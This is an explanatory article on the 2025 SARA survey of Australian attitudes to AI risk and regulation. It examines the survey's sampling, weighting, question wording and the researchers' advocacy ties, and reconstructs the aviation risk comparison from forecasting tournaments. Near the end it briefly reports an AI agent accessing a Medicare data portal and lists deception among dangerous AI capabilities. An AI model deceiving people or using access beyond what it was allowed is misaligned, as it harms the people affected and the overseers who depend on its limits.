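# SARA 2025: the survey of Australians on AI risk and regulation

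## What is SARA, and how was the 2025 survey carried out?

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) is a national survey of Australian adults about the dangers of AI, trust in the companies that build it, and the government's role in controlling it. The University of Queensland and Ready Research, a behavioural science group with an academic arm at the university, began it in early 2024. Michael Noetel, an associate professor of psychology at the university, led the second wave in 2025, which had 933 respondents. His main collaborator on SARA has been Alexander Saeri, an AI governance researcher at the university who also directs the AI Risk Initiative at the MIT FutureTech research group.

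The survey grew out of a debate about regulating AI. *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024) reports that in 2023 more than 500 people and organisations sent the Australian government submissions on its discussion paper about safe and responsible AI. In January 2024 the government responded with an interim plan that relied on existing laws, voluntary safety standards and voluntary labels. People who write submissions tend to have a stake in the outcome or a strong opinion about it, but a survey can also reach people who have neither. The SARA team began surveying Australians, also in January 2024, with the stated aim of producing evidence that governments and companies could act on.

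By 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, was arguing that AI-specific regulation should be a "last resort", because badly designed rules could slow innovation. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) used the new survey results to argue against the Commission. The 2024 results would have supported this argument less well. They showed which risks worried people and which policies they favoured, but the team acknowledged at the time that it did not know whether people would have answered differently if the questions had described the downsides of caution. The 2025 survey asked about such downsides directly, for instance whether people would accept a delay of ten or fifty years in the development of advanced AI.

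### The 2024 design

For the 2024 wave, 1,141 adults living in Australia filled in an online questionnaire between 18 January and 5 February. They came from the panel of the Online Research Unit, an Australian research company. An online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards. The Social Research Centre's *Australian Comparative Study of Survey Methods* (2024) used three such panels. Their members went from the panel's website to the questionnaire and back, so the panel company could record who had finished. One company put the value of a completed survey at about $1, probably in points towards a gift voucher.

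Members of a panel like this chose to join it, and nobody can calculate the chance that any given Australian had of being sampled, so statisticians call it a nonprobability sample. The alternative is to pick people at random from the population and then persuade them to join. Australia has such a panel, Life in Australia, which the Social Research Centre's *Wave 109 Survey* (2025) used to ask people about age checks on websites. Some panel members answer offline, and the Social Research Centre publishes a response rate that accounts for people who turned down its invitations. An opt-in panel has no real equivalent of that rate because most of the population was never invited.

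The SARA team used quota sampling, which means recruiting until each group reaches a set number of people, to stop the sample from filling up with whoever answered fastest. The 2024 quotas covered gender, age group and state or territory. For example, once enough Victorians had answered, the survey closed to other Victorians. Which Victorians took part still depended on chance and on who was willing.

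The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund funded the 2024 wave. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how people can do the most good, and many of its members regard advanced AI as one of the gravest dangers of the century. The University of Queensland's research ethics reviewers approved the project.

### From a sample to a national estimate

The 2024 quotas did not cover education, so a sample could match the country on gender, age and state but still include far too many graduates. The team corrected for this afterwards with multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP), a statistical method that adjusts survey answers to match the make-up of the population. For this, the team used 2021 Census data on sex, age, state or territory, and education.

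An invented example illustrates poststratification, the second half of the name. Suppose 1,000 people say in a survey whether they agree with a statement, and we sort them into four groups.

| Invented group | People in sample | Share who agree | Share of adults in census | Contribution to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, degree | 350 | 60% | 20% | 12.0 points |
| Under 50, no degree | 200 | 70% | 30% | 21.0 points |
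| 50 or over, degree | 250 | 80% | 15% | 12.0 points |
| 50 or over, no degree | 200 | 90% | 35% | 31.5 points |

Of the 1,000 people in the sample, 730 agree, or 73%. But graduates make up 60% of the sample and only 35% of the invented population, and they agree less often than non-graduates of the same age. To correct for this, the analyst multiplies the percentage who agree in each of the four groups by that group's share of the census population, then adds the results to get 76.5%.

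With real data, the groups soon become too small for this. Two sexes, eight states and territories, six age bands and four levels of education would make 384 groups, or about three respondents each in a survey of 1,141. (The numbers of age bands and education levels are again invented.) Some groups would be empty. Before any weighting, the multilevel regression therefore estimates how answers vary with each characteristic across the whole sample, and uses those patterns to make the estimate for each small group more stable.

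Suppose all four respondents in a group agree. That is weak evidence that everyone like them in Australia agrees. If the pattern in the rest of the sample points to 75%, the model's estimate falls between 75% and 100%, and it is closer to 75% when the group is smaller. In a simplified version, the analyst counts the wider pattern as, say, 16 extra respondents, so the estimate is (4 × 100% + 16 × 75%) ÷ 20, or 80%. If the group had 400 respondents who all agreed, the estimate would be 99%. In a real model, the data determine how much the wider pattern counts.

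### The 2025 design and its margin of error

The 2025 wave had 933 respondents. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the technical report to 26 November 2025. A day earlier, the campaign group Australians for AI Safety quoted some of the results in a press release, *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), as a finding from that month. This doesn't establish when the interviews took place.

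Noetel does not name the panel, quotas, weighting method or funder in his article, and refers readers to the technical report. The 2024 survey's details are not a safe substitute, because the panel, weighting and funder may have changed since then, and any of those changes could shift the results.

The sample size does allow a calculation of the simple margin of error, the range within which a survey percentage could differ from the true one through sampling chance alone. For a percentage p (written as a fraction) and n respondents, the usual formula is

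1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, meaning that if researchers repeatedly drew new random samples, about 95 in 100 results would fall within the margin of the true figure. With 933 people and an answer of 50%, the square root is 0.0164 and the margin is 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points either way. The margin is widest at 50% and shrinks to about 1.5 points for an answer of 94%. For a subgroup of half the sample, the margin at 50% grows to about 4.5 points.

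The 2024 wave surveyed 1,141 people, so its margin of error is 2.9 points for a result of 50%. Chance affects both waves, so the margin for a change between 2024 and 2025 is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. On an evenly divided question, chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain a change of more than about 4.3 points.

All these figures are minimums, because weighting usually reduces precision. In the invented survey above, the 200 older people without degrees represented 35% of the population, so an odd result among them would have moved the total substantially. Pollsters express the loss of precision as an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would give the same precision. With simple census weights, the 1,000 invented respondents would have an effective sample size of about 790.

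The Australia Institute (2025), a think tank, published a full methodology statement for an online poll on AI in October 2025. Weighting reduced the poll's effective sample from 1,500 to 1,050. The statement gives a margin of error of ±2.53 points for the effective sample, but the formula gives 2.53 for the full 1,500 and 3.02 for 1,050. Assuming weighting reduced SARA 2025's effective sample by the same proportion, its 933 respondents would count as about 650 and the margin would be 3.8 points. MRP can recover some of this precision by using patterns across the whole sample to improve estimates for small groups, and the team used it to calculate confidence intervals in 2024.

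### What weighting cannot repair

The formula assumes a random sample, and an opt-in panel is not one. Weighting corrects for the characteristics the analyst includes. It assumes that, within each group, people who answered resemble those who did not.

That assumption can be false without any sign of it in the data. In the invented survey, 90% of the older people without degrees agreed. If half of all such people in the country would never join an online panel, and only 70% of that half agree, then the true figure for the group is 80%. The true national figure is then 73%, while the weighted estimate is 76.5%. The plain count, also 73%, would have been right by accident. A larger sample from the same panel would have the same bias, with a smaller margin of error.

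Online panels probably include few Australians who rarely go online, read little English or see no point in answering questions for a dollar. This is a particular problem for a survey about AI, because being comfortable with technology may well affect both who joins a panel and what they think of AI. It is hard to say which way this would skew the results. People who avoid the internet may distrust AI more than panel members do, or they may have thought about it less and worry less.

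Weighting also cannot undo the effect of a question's wording. Noetel and colleagues reported in 2024 that 80% of Australians agreed that preventing "catastrophic risks" from advanced AI should be a global priority. Elsewhere the team described the same result as agreement about the risk of *extinction*. A catastrophe need not involve extinction, so readers need to see the question as respondents saw it to know what they agreed to.

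### Researchers who are also advocates

The wording matters even more here because the people who wrote the questions take a public side in the debate. Noetel and colleagues ended their 2024 article with a list of measures, including a dedicated AI regulator, independent audits of high-risk systems, corporate liability for harm and a safety laboratory able to examine the most advanced models. In January 2026, Noetel called for mandatory safety testing of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. When the government announced its AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, both lead researchers commented through Australians for AI Safety. Noetel wanted a leader who would focus on frontier AI and have credibility in Silicon Valley. Saeri wanted enough money for scarce talent and computing power, and a mission focused on severe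 or catastrophic harm.

These connections are public. The University of Queensland's biography, *Associate Professor Michael Noetel*, gives his goal as "safeguarding humanity's future through effective AI governance", and Noetel's own profile lists him as chair and director of Effective Altruism Australia. He, Saeri and Peter Slattery founded Ready Research in 2019 as a volunteer group for research on causes that matter to effective altruists. Its stated purposes include reducing existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable disaster. In 2024, then, the survey's funder and lead researchers belonged to the same movement, which was already concerned about AI risk.

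That is not a reason to discard the percentages. Researchers often study what they care about, and their convictions don't change how many of 933 people ticked a box. Convictions can more easily affect which questions are asked and which answers become headlines. One example is the aviation comparison behind the claim that AI is 4,000 times riskier than the public expects. Australians for AI Safety had already argued that strict safety rules had allowed aviation to flourish and would do the same for AI, in a press release that the Journal of Cyber Policy carried as *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence*. It is unknown whether the release influenced the questionnaire, but the comparison was part of the campaign for regulation before the 2025 results appeared.

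Letting outsiders repeat the work protects against such influence. If critics have the exact questions, in order and with every answer option, they can spot leading phrases or try different wording on a new sample. With the anonymous individual answers and the analysis code, other statisticians can change the weights and see whether a result holds. The team wrote its 2024 analysis in R, a free statistical programming language, and promised then to put the data and code online. Ready Research says it uses R and the code-sharing site GitHub to keep its analysis transparent. The 2024 project also passed an ethics review, but that review was meant to protect respondents' consent and privacy, so the approval doesn't show that the questions were fair.

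## What did Australians say about trust, regulation and an AI safety institute?

Fewer than one in four people in the 2025 survey trusted technology companies to ensure AI is safe, and about three in four worried more about too little regulation than too much. Nine in ten expected to trust AI more if Australia had an AI safety institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The institute figure comes from the Australians for AI Safety press release, and the other results come from Noetel's article.

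| Answer, as reported | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trust technology companies to ensure AI is safe | 23% |
| Privacy concerns stop people using AI | 57% |
| "I don't trust the companies making AI" | 32% |
| Worry that the government won't regulate AI enough | 74% |
| Worry that the government will regulate AI too much | 26% |
| Regulation already lags behind the technology | 83% |
| Government should put managing risks before driving innovation | 72% |
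| Would trust AI more with an AISI working to understand the risks | 90% |
| Would trust AI more with mandatory testing of frontier systems, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection | about 90% |

Sampling error matters little for majorities this large. By the simple formula, the margin of error is 2.8 points for the 74% and 2.7 points for the 23%. The wording of the questions could matter much more, but Noetel paraphrases them and quotes only one answer option, the sentence about distrusting the companies. If the trust question offered a scale with a midpoint, for example, the 77% who did not express trust would include undecided people as well as people who distrust the companies.

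A poll two months later found a similar result using different wording. Talbot Mills Research surveyed 2,010 Australian adults online between 20 and 28 January 2026 and asked which of two statements was closer to their view. Only 28% thought that AI companies were probably working hard on ethical outputs and appropriate guardrails, while 62% thought the companies were more likely to be "pursuing profits at any cost". The results appear in *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), which the philanthropic Minderoo Foundation hosts for Safe AI, a campaign for clear and enforceable rules. The second statement is harsh, and neither suits someone who thinks that companies care about both profit and safety. Even so, the wording would need to have had a very large effect to hide general confidence in the companies.

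People can distrust companies without having much faith in government. When Talbot Mills asked who should be most responsible for managing the risks of AI, 38% chose the government and 27% chose technology companies. In one of its focus groups, described in *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026), a woman in Sydney acknowledged the lack of trust in government but wanted it to manage AI anyway, because "I would distrust individual corporations more".

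### The missing middle

The 74% comes from a forced choice, a question with two opposed answers and no middle option. Some people choose a middle option because it sounds sensible or because they have not thought about the subject. A forced choice shows which way they lean, but not how far. The 74% could include both someone who thinks the government is doing nearly enough and someone who wants to halt AI development.

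The Talbot Mills poll shows how much difference a middle option makes. Its first question offered three approaches to regulating AI:

- "Strict rules that limit risk, even if it slows innovation"
- a balanced approach, with clear rules to protect people that still allow innovation
- minimal rules, which would let the market decide and regulate only "if issues arise".

People who chose the balanced approach were then asked which way they leaned, "even if only slightly". Talbot Mills added their answers to those of people who had chosen strict or minimal rules at the start.

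| Preferred approach, January 2026 | With a middle option | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 36% | 69% |
| Balanced approach | 53% | – |
| Minimal rules | 5% | 22% |
| Unsure | 5% | 9% |

Of the 53% who had first chosen balance, about 33 percentage points went to strict rules, 17 to minimal rules and 4 to "unsure" (the figures are rounded). So balance was the first choice of nearly half of the 69% who favoured strict rules. The campaign's summary presents the 69% as the result when Australians have to choose between minimal and strict rules, which makes the preference sound firmer than a slight lean.

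If we leave out the people who were still unsure, strict rules win by 76% to 24%, very close to SARA's 74% to 26%. The match may be partly luck, because one question was about worries and the other about preferences. But it suggests that a result like SARA's can come from a population whose most popular answer is in the middle.

The balanced option also included "clear rules to protect people", so choosing it did not mean being content with the present law. In all, 89% of respondents chose either that option or strict rules. The balanced option was also the most attractive of the three as written, because it offered both protection and innovation and mentioned no drawbacks. Fewer people might have chosen it if it had been described as "some rules, with some risk and some delay". Preferences had also changed since August 2025, when 28% chose strict rules and 61% the balanced approach.

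The same caution applies to the 72% in SARA who put managing risks before driving innovation. Noetel does not say whether respondents could answer that both mattered equally. People can also believe, as 83% do, that regulation lags behind the technology without wanting any particular law. A woman in a Perth focus group feared that the government "might be too slow to be able to keep up", though she also thought nobody else could do the job.

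### Trusting more, supporting and using

The 90% for an AISI measures an expected change in trust. A person who distrusts AI completely, and would distrust it slightly less with an institute, counts as much as a person whose doubts would disappear. The figure also doesn't measure support, since someone could expect a safeguard to increase their trust but oppose it as too expensive. *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, a briefing on the 2024 wave, gave a more direct measure of support by reporting how people viewed government action.

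Support also barely differed from one safeguard to another. Noetel gives a single figure, nine in ten, for testing, audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and support for the AISI was the same. It seems more likely that most people would welcome almost any measure that sounded protective than that Australians value all five about equally. If so, a government cannot use the results to decide which one to adopt first.

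After the government announced the AISI, a January 2026 Talbot Mills poll described it as a body intended to "strengthen Australia's ability to keep people safe from AI" and asked whether the approach would be effective. Although the description was favourable, only 57% expected it to be effective, including 12% who expected it to be very effective. Another 24% expected it to be ineffective, and 18% were unsure.

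If 90% of these same respondents had said that an AISI would make them trust AI more, at least 33% (90 + 43 − 100) would have said so while expecting the institute to fail or being unsure about it. This overlap is hypothetical because the two surveys had different samples, but it fits the idea that many of SARA's respondents had only a small gain in trust in mind.

By January 2026, too few people knew about the institute for it to have changed public trust much. Only 4% of Talbot Mills's respondents recalled seeing or hearing about any new government plans on AI in the past few months. When the online survey named the AISI and the National AI Plan, the government's overall AI strategy, 9% said they had heard of either. Awareness ranged from 17% among people under 30 to 2% among people aged 60 or over.

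### Does distrust hold back adoption?

In Noetel's summary, the Productivity Commission argues that AI-specific regulation should be a last resort, partly because privacy, consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws already exist. A lender that rejects people because of their race does the same wrong whether a clerk or a computer program makes the decision, so a separate law about the program may add little. Bad rules could also waste the productivity gains that AI might bring. Noetel grants that this logic makes sense.

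Noetel replies that the Commission is wrong to see over-regulation as a barrier to AI adoption. The government wants Australians to use AI, but he says they hold back because they do not trust the companies that make it. He argues that safeguards would increase trust and therefore use. He adds that most people would accept even a long delay in AI development to make it safer.

The survey's figures on barriers only partly support this argument. Privacy was the leading barrier, at 57%, compared with 32% for distrust of the companies. The two overlap, since someone who worries about what happens to their data may be worrying about what the company will do with it. But privacy law is one of the existing frameworks the Commission would rely on, so a government could respond to the most common complaint by strengthening that law, without passing an AI-specific one. Mandatory tests of frontier models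 would do less for these people, because testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon would do little to reassure someone who fears that a chatbot will leak their medical history.

Talbot Mills's focus groups in May 2026 had similar results. The researchers showed 34 participants eight areas for action and asked each to choose the three that would most increase their trust in AI. Protecting personal data was the most common choice in every group. The other seven areas included children's use of chatbots, scams and the labelling of AI-generated content. Frontier testing was not on the list, so the exercise cannot show how participants would have ranked it.

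Much better evidence for Noetel's view comes from a survey of more than 2,300 Australians by the Tech Policy Design Institute, a Canberra think tank. *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 85% backed government regulation and 70% said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place. Nearly half were open to AI but waiting for safeguards, and another 40% already used it but would feel more comfortable with better governance. Johanna Weaver, the think tank's executive director, concludes, as Noetel does, that regulation is the foundation for adoption.

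These figures link rules to use directly, which SARA's trust question does not. But they are people's predictions about their own behaviour, and people who want regulation can easily say they would use AI more as a way of expressing that wish. The think tank's results are also compatible with part of the Commission's approach. Respondents put privacy and control of personal data among the first issues for government to address, and 49% preferred rules for particular sectors, either alone or combined with a general AI Act. However, sector rules can be new and specific to AI, so this preference does not imply support for leaving the law as it stands.

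Data on actual AI use are less favourable to Noetel's argument. Telsyte's *Four in five AI users now engage monthly* (2026) estimates that the number of AI users in Australia grew by more than 6 million between June 2025 and May 2026, to 17.4 million. Daily users rose from about 2 million to 5.2 million. Roy Morgan's *13.6 million Australians now use AI tools* (2026) gives a lower total because it counts use within an average four weeks, but that is still 58% of people aged 14 and over. The growth occurred while the government was relying on existing laws.

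Many people evidently use products from companies they distrust. In the Talbot Mills poll, 54% of AI users thought the companies were more likely to be pursuing profits at any cost. The published figures imply that about 73% of everyone else thought so. Distrust was therefore more common among people who didn't use AI, as Noetel's argument requires, but the causation could run in either direction, since people may trust AI more after trying it. Age could also explain some of the gap, because people over 60 were both the least likely to use AI and the most likely to doubt the companies.

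*The AI Trust Index*, by the market research firm Fifth Quadrant, found that Australians trust AI less with health, loans and insurance claims than with everyday tasks. A person who asks a chatbot for recipes every day may refuse to use one for a diagnosis. If the largest economic gains lie in these sensitive areas, low trust could reduce those gains even in a country where most people use AI, and counts of users would not show the loss.

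Noetel also argues that education campaigns about AI's benefits will not increase adoption. The evidence on this is mixed. The Australian National University (ANU) surveyed more than 3,500 adults in late 2025, in partnership with Google, which sells AI products. ANU's *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026) names two barriers to adoption: concerns about personal data, and a lack of training and skills. Better training would presumably help with the second. But Lagonsin reports that respondents who broadly understood AI were 39% more likely to support regulation than those who knew little or nothing about it. Teaching people about AI might therefore get more of them to use it without making them more satisfied with the lack of rules.

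Noetel's figures are good evidence against the view that the public would resent AI regulation, but none of these surveys can settle the Commission's main worry, which is the cost of rules to the firms that develop and deploy AI. Consumers know what stops them from using a chatbot, but they are in no position to know whether an audit requirement would lead a hospital software company to cancel a product.

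### From the institute to a proposed regulator

Ministers Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton announced the AISI on 25 November 2025. It would open in early 2026 to monitor, test and share information on new AI technologies and their risks, according to MLex's *New AI safety institute to respond to risks, harms, Australian government says* (2025). Australians for AI Safety cited SARA's results the same day and described the announcement as a response to public demand, but this does not mean the survey caused the decision. Experts had been calling for an institute since 2023, and the Business Council of Australia also wanted one.

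The National AI Plan followed in December, and its position on regulation was closer to the Commission's than to Noetel's. The government had been considering mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, but IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* explains that it chose to build on existing laws instead. The government also promised A$29.9 million for the AISI, while the British institute had £66 million a year. Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* reports that the governing Labor Party rejected a standalone AI law, which former minister Ed Husic had wanted.

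The AI Safety Institute (AISI) produces technical advice and promotes responsible practice, but it has no power over companies. Centre for Future Work's *Government light touch regulation* points out that the AISI is neither a regulator nor a statutory body (one set up by an Act of Parliament). So of the five safeguards that SARA's respondents said would increase their trust, the government had adopted the one that placed no obligations on AI developers.

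In mid-2026 the government changed course. In May, Charlton's response to the Tech Policy Design Institute's findings was still to have existing agencies handle emerging risks, MLex reported. On 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced "Australian Standards for AI" and an Office of AI in his own department, with legislation to follow early in 2027, Sinha and Maguire reported in *Australian PM announces national AI framework, legislation expected in 2027* (2026). Albanese compared the moment to the 1920s, when Australia took a coordinated national approach to civil aviation, according to Computer Weekly.

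A group of ministers published AI safety priorities the following week. Henry Fraser, of Queensland University of Technology's law school, lists them as a digital duty of care, further privacy reform, workplace safety, consumer risks such as surveillance pricing, and rules for automated decisions by government. Most of these are closer to the everyday worries in the focus groups than to catastrophic risk. The AISI was responsible for the frontier work. In its statement of the priorities, the Australian Government said the AISI had by then begun safety testing of frontier systems and started research with CSIRO, the national science agency, on subjects including alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend). The AISI had also finished a project on the risks when several AI systems interact.

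On 6 October the government began consulting on mandatory standards for the safety of frontier models and the power and water use of data centres, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). Meanwhile, a parliamentary committee was examining whether existing laws were adequate and was due to report on 30 November, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The government has also proposed an AI safety regulator. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* links the proposal to an incident in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, accessed a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

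## How much risk from AI would Australians accept, and is the aviation comparison sound?

Almost all respondents to SARA 2025 wanted AI to be at least as safe as flying, and most would rather wait for advanced AI than accept a substantial risk of catastrophe.

| Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety of AI compared with commercial aviation | 94% expect AI systems to meet or exceed aviation's safety standards |
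| A 10-year delay in advanced AI, to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% would support it |
| A 50-year delay | A majority would support it |
| A 1% catastrophic risk, in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer | Half would not accept it |

Noetel paraphrases these questions too, and he does not say how the questions defined a catastrophe or whether the 50-year delay would cut the risk by the same amount as the 10-year one. The word "expect" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to an obligation or a prediction. The 94% probably describes what people think AI companies owe them rather than what they think the companies will do.

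As paraphrased, the aviation question mentioned no downside to a higher safety standard. Anyone who chose a lower one would have been accepting a more dangerous product for nothing in return, so a figure above 90% is unsurprising. Few respondents would have known aviation's death rate. They knew that planes rarely crash and that the industry has strict rules, so the 94% is better evidence that people want great care taken than that they support any particular number of deaths.

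Noetel nevertheless quantifies the comparison with aviation. He puts the risk of death from flying at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. He says AI is at least 4,000 times riskier according to expert assessments, and 30,000 times riskier according to AI experts. He likens this to five Dreamliners crashing every day. The University of Queensland repeated both multiples the next day.

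### Rebuilding the 4,000

Noetel's article does not show the calculation, but we can work backwards. Multiplying 150 deaths by 4,000 gives 600,000 a year, or about 1,640 a day. That would fill five planes with about 330 people each, roughly the capacity of the largest Boeing Dreamliner. The rest of this calculation is reconstructed from published forecasts, and the SARA team may have reached its figures another way.

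The likely source is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on AI and other global threats, as well as "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Ezra Karger, who led the tournament, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that it defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

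The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. The AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%. Noetel's range for catastrophic risk, 2% to 12% by 2100, matches the two groups' catastrophe forecasts.

To compare them with aviation, we can calculate expected deaths, which are the number of people an event would kill multiplied by its probability. With a world population of 8 billion, the superforecasters' figures give:

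- extinction: 0.38% × 8 billion = 30.4 million
- catastrophe short of extinction: (2.13% − 0.38%) × 800 million = 14 million.

The subtraction avoids counting extinction twice. The total is 44.4 million expected deaths, and spreading them over 75 years gives the annual figure.

| Forecasters | Expected deaths by 2100 | Per year | Multiple of aviation's 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 44.4 million | 592,000 | about 3,900 |
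| AI experts | 312 million | 4.2 million | about 28,000 |

Both results are close to the published multiples. Counting extinction alone would give about 2,700 and 21,000, so the SARA team probably included smaller catastrophes.

Noetel describes the forecasters behind the whole 2% to 12% range as having proven records in prediction tournaments. If the range does come from this tournament, that description fits the superforecasters, who gave the 2%, but the 12% came from people the organisers recruited for their knowledge of AI.

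### A record and a forecast

AI is not killing 600,000 people a year, though Noetel writes that Australians "currently face" this level of risk. Aviation's 150 is a count of people who died, while the 592,000 is an average over possible futures. In most of those futures AI causes no catastrophe, and in a few it kills hundreds of millions of people or everyone. The superforecasters estimate a 98% chance that the world reaches 2100 without an AI catastrophe of this size.

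Dividing by 75 also treats the danger as recurring every year. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) distinguishes yearly risks from those that make more sense as the risk of a one-time event. If the danger lies mainly in the first release of a far more capable system, the risk is high in the year of that release and almost zero in most other years.

The tournament's forecasts for 2030 show how uneven the risk could be. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 0.01% and of extinction at 0.0001%. Over the eight years from 2022, the same arithmetic gives about 11,000 expected deaths a year, or 73 times the toll from aviation. The AI experts' figures of 0.35% and 0.02% give about 530,000 a year, or 3,500 times that toll. The experts' forecasts therefore put the risk for this decade slightly below Noetel's "at least 4,000" times, and the superforecasters' forecasts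 put it far below.

How much more dangerous AI appears than flying also depends on the unit. A risk of 1 in 30 million per flight and 150 deaths a year together imply 4.5 billion passenger trips a year, or about one every two years for each person on Earth. The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 gives the average person a yearly risk of about 1 in 13,500 of dying in an AI catastrophe. Someone who took 50 flights a year would have a yearly risk of 1 in 600,000 of dying from flying, so AI would be 44 times as dangerous for that person. The figure of 4,000 times compares worldwide death tolls, and flying's toll is small partly because billions of people seldom or never fly. AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight, so there is no natural unit for comparing the two.

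### How far to trust the forecasts

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely moved either side, although the tournament was designed to encourage debate and participants had incentives to share their best arguments. A follow-up project brought together people who were especially worried about AI and people who were especially sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

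Aviation forecasts are based on a huge number of past flights. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction by AI has no suitable reference class, meaning a set of similar past events used to estimate how often something happens. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. But even the collapse of the Soviet Union, a standard example of a hard-to-predict event, had closer precedents than human extinction by AI.

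A good forecasting record doesn't settle who is right either. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the tournament's participants on the 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and accuracy on these short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, while experts had given 8.6%. If faster progress makes AI more dangerous, this is a reason to suspect that the superforecasters' risk estimate is too low, though they could have misjudged the speed of progress and still be right about the risk that AI kills everyone.

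Even with these weaknesses, the comparison has some merit. Expected deaths are a standard way to compare hazards, including those that have never occurred. A city uses the same reasoning when it builds a flood barrier against a once-in-a-thousand-years storm. AI's expected deaths would match aviation's 150 a year only if the superforecasters' estimates were about 4,000 times too high, which would put the true chance of extinction by 2100 at about one in a million. If the estimates were 100 times too high, AI's expected deaths would still be about 40 times aviation's. The reconstruction is also cautious in one respect, because it assumes that every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 10% of humanity, the minimum.

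There is therefore little reason to trust the exact multiple, but anyone who gives these forecasts any weight will find the direction of the gap hard to dispute. The essay raises a more serious objection, that policy should not be based on such probabilities at all. A government that accepted this objection could still regulate AI strictly, but it would have to justify the rules without a figure for how dangerous AI is.

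### What experts have said since

More recent forecasts give a similar range. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AI killing more than 10% of humanity, using the same five-year window. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the probability by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 was slow, and at 10% if it was rapid. In the slow scenario AI was only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it could match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Counting only the minimum death toll, these estimates imply about 1,400 and 7,100 times aviation's deaths. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that as of March 2026 users of Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about 3 percentage points due to AI.

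The institute also asked about disasters closer in size to a plane crash. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public gave 35%. So people can want very safe AI and still think an accident is less likely than experts do.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher probabilities for a much nearer date. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 types of AI risk, each rating only those within their expertise. For each type, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The experts gave 18 of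 the 24 types at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

These percentages cannot be used in the aviation calculation, because a catastrophe in this study could be an event that killed nobody, such as a wave of cybercrime. The definition covered, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than US$100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, which helps to explain why its estimates for 2030 were so much lower. If every catastrophe killed exactly 1 million people, a 21.5% chance over five years would mean 43,000 expected deaths a year, or nearly 290 times aviation's toll. The risks also cannot be added together,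 because one disaster could fall under several of them.

The Delphi study is not independent support for SARA either, because Saeri and Noetel lead both projects. Noetel also wrote the first draft of the Delphi paper and worked on its analysis. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but, according to the paper, did not influence the results. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried, and they describe the percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated real-world frequencies.

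The Delphi study also compares AI with aviation, but its comparison concerns responsibility for safety. Its summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, notes that passengers suffer most when planes fail, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing failures. Mandatory standards, enforcement and legal liability give them a reason to do so, and AI has few such mechanisms. This argument for aviation-style rules does not depend on whether the true multiple is 40 or 4,000.

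### Can people answer questions like these?

After the 2024 wave, a reader of the team's online briefing worried that the survey had led people to express more concern than they felt, because their answers seemed surprisingly close to the views of existential risk specialists. A member of the team replied that most people, himself included, were probably bad at judging probabilities between 0.001% and 10%, and asked how to make the trade-offs clearer.

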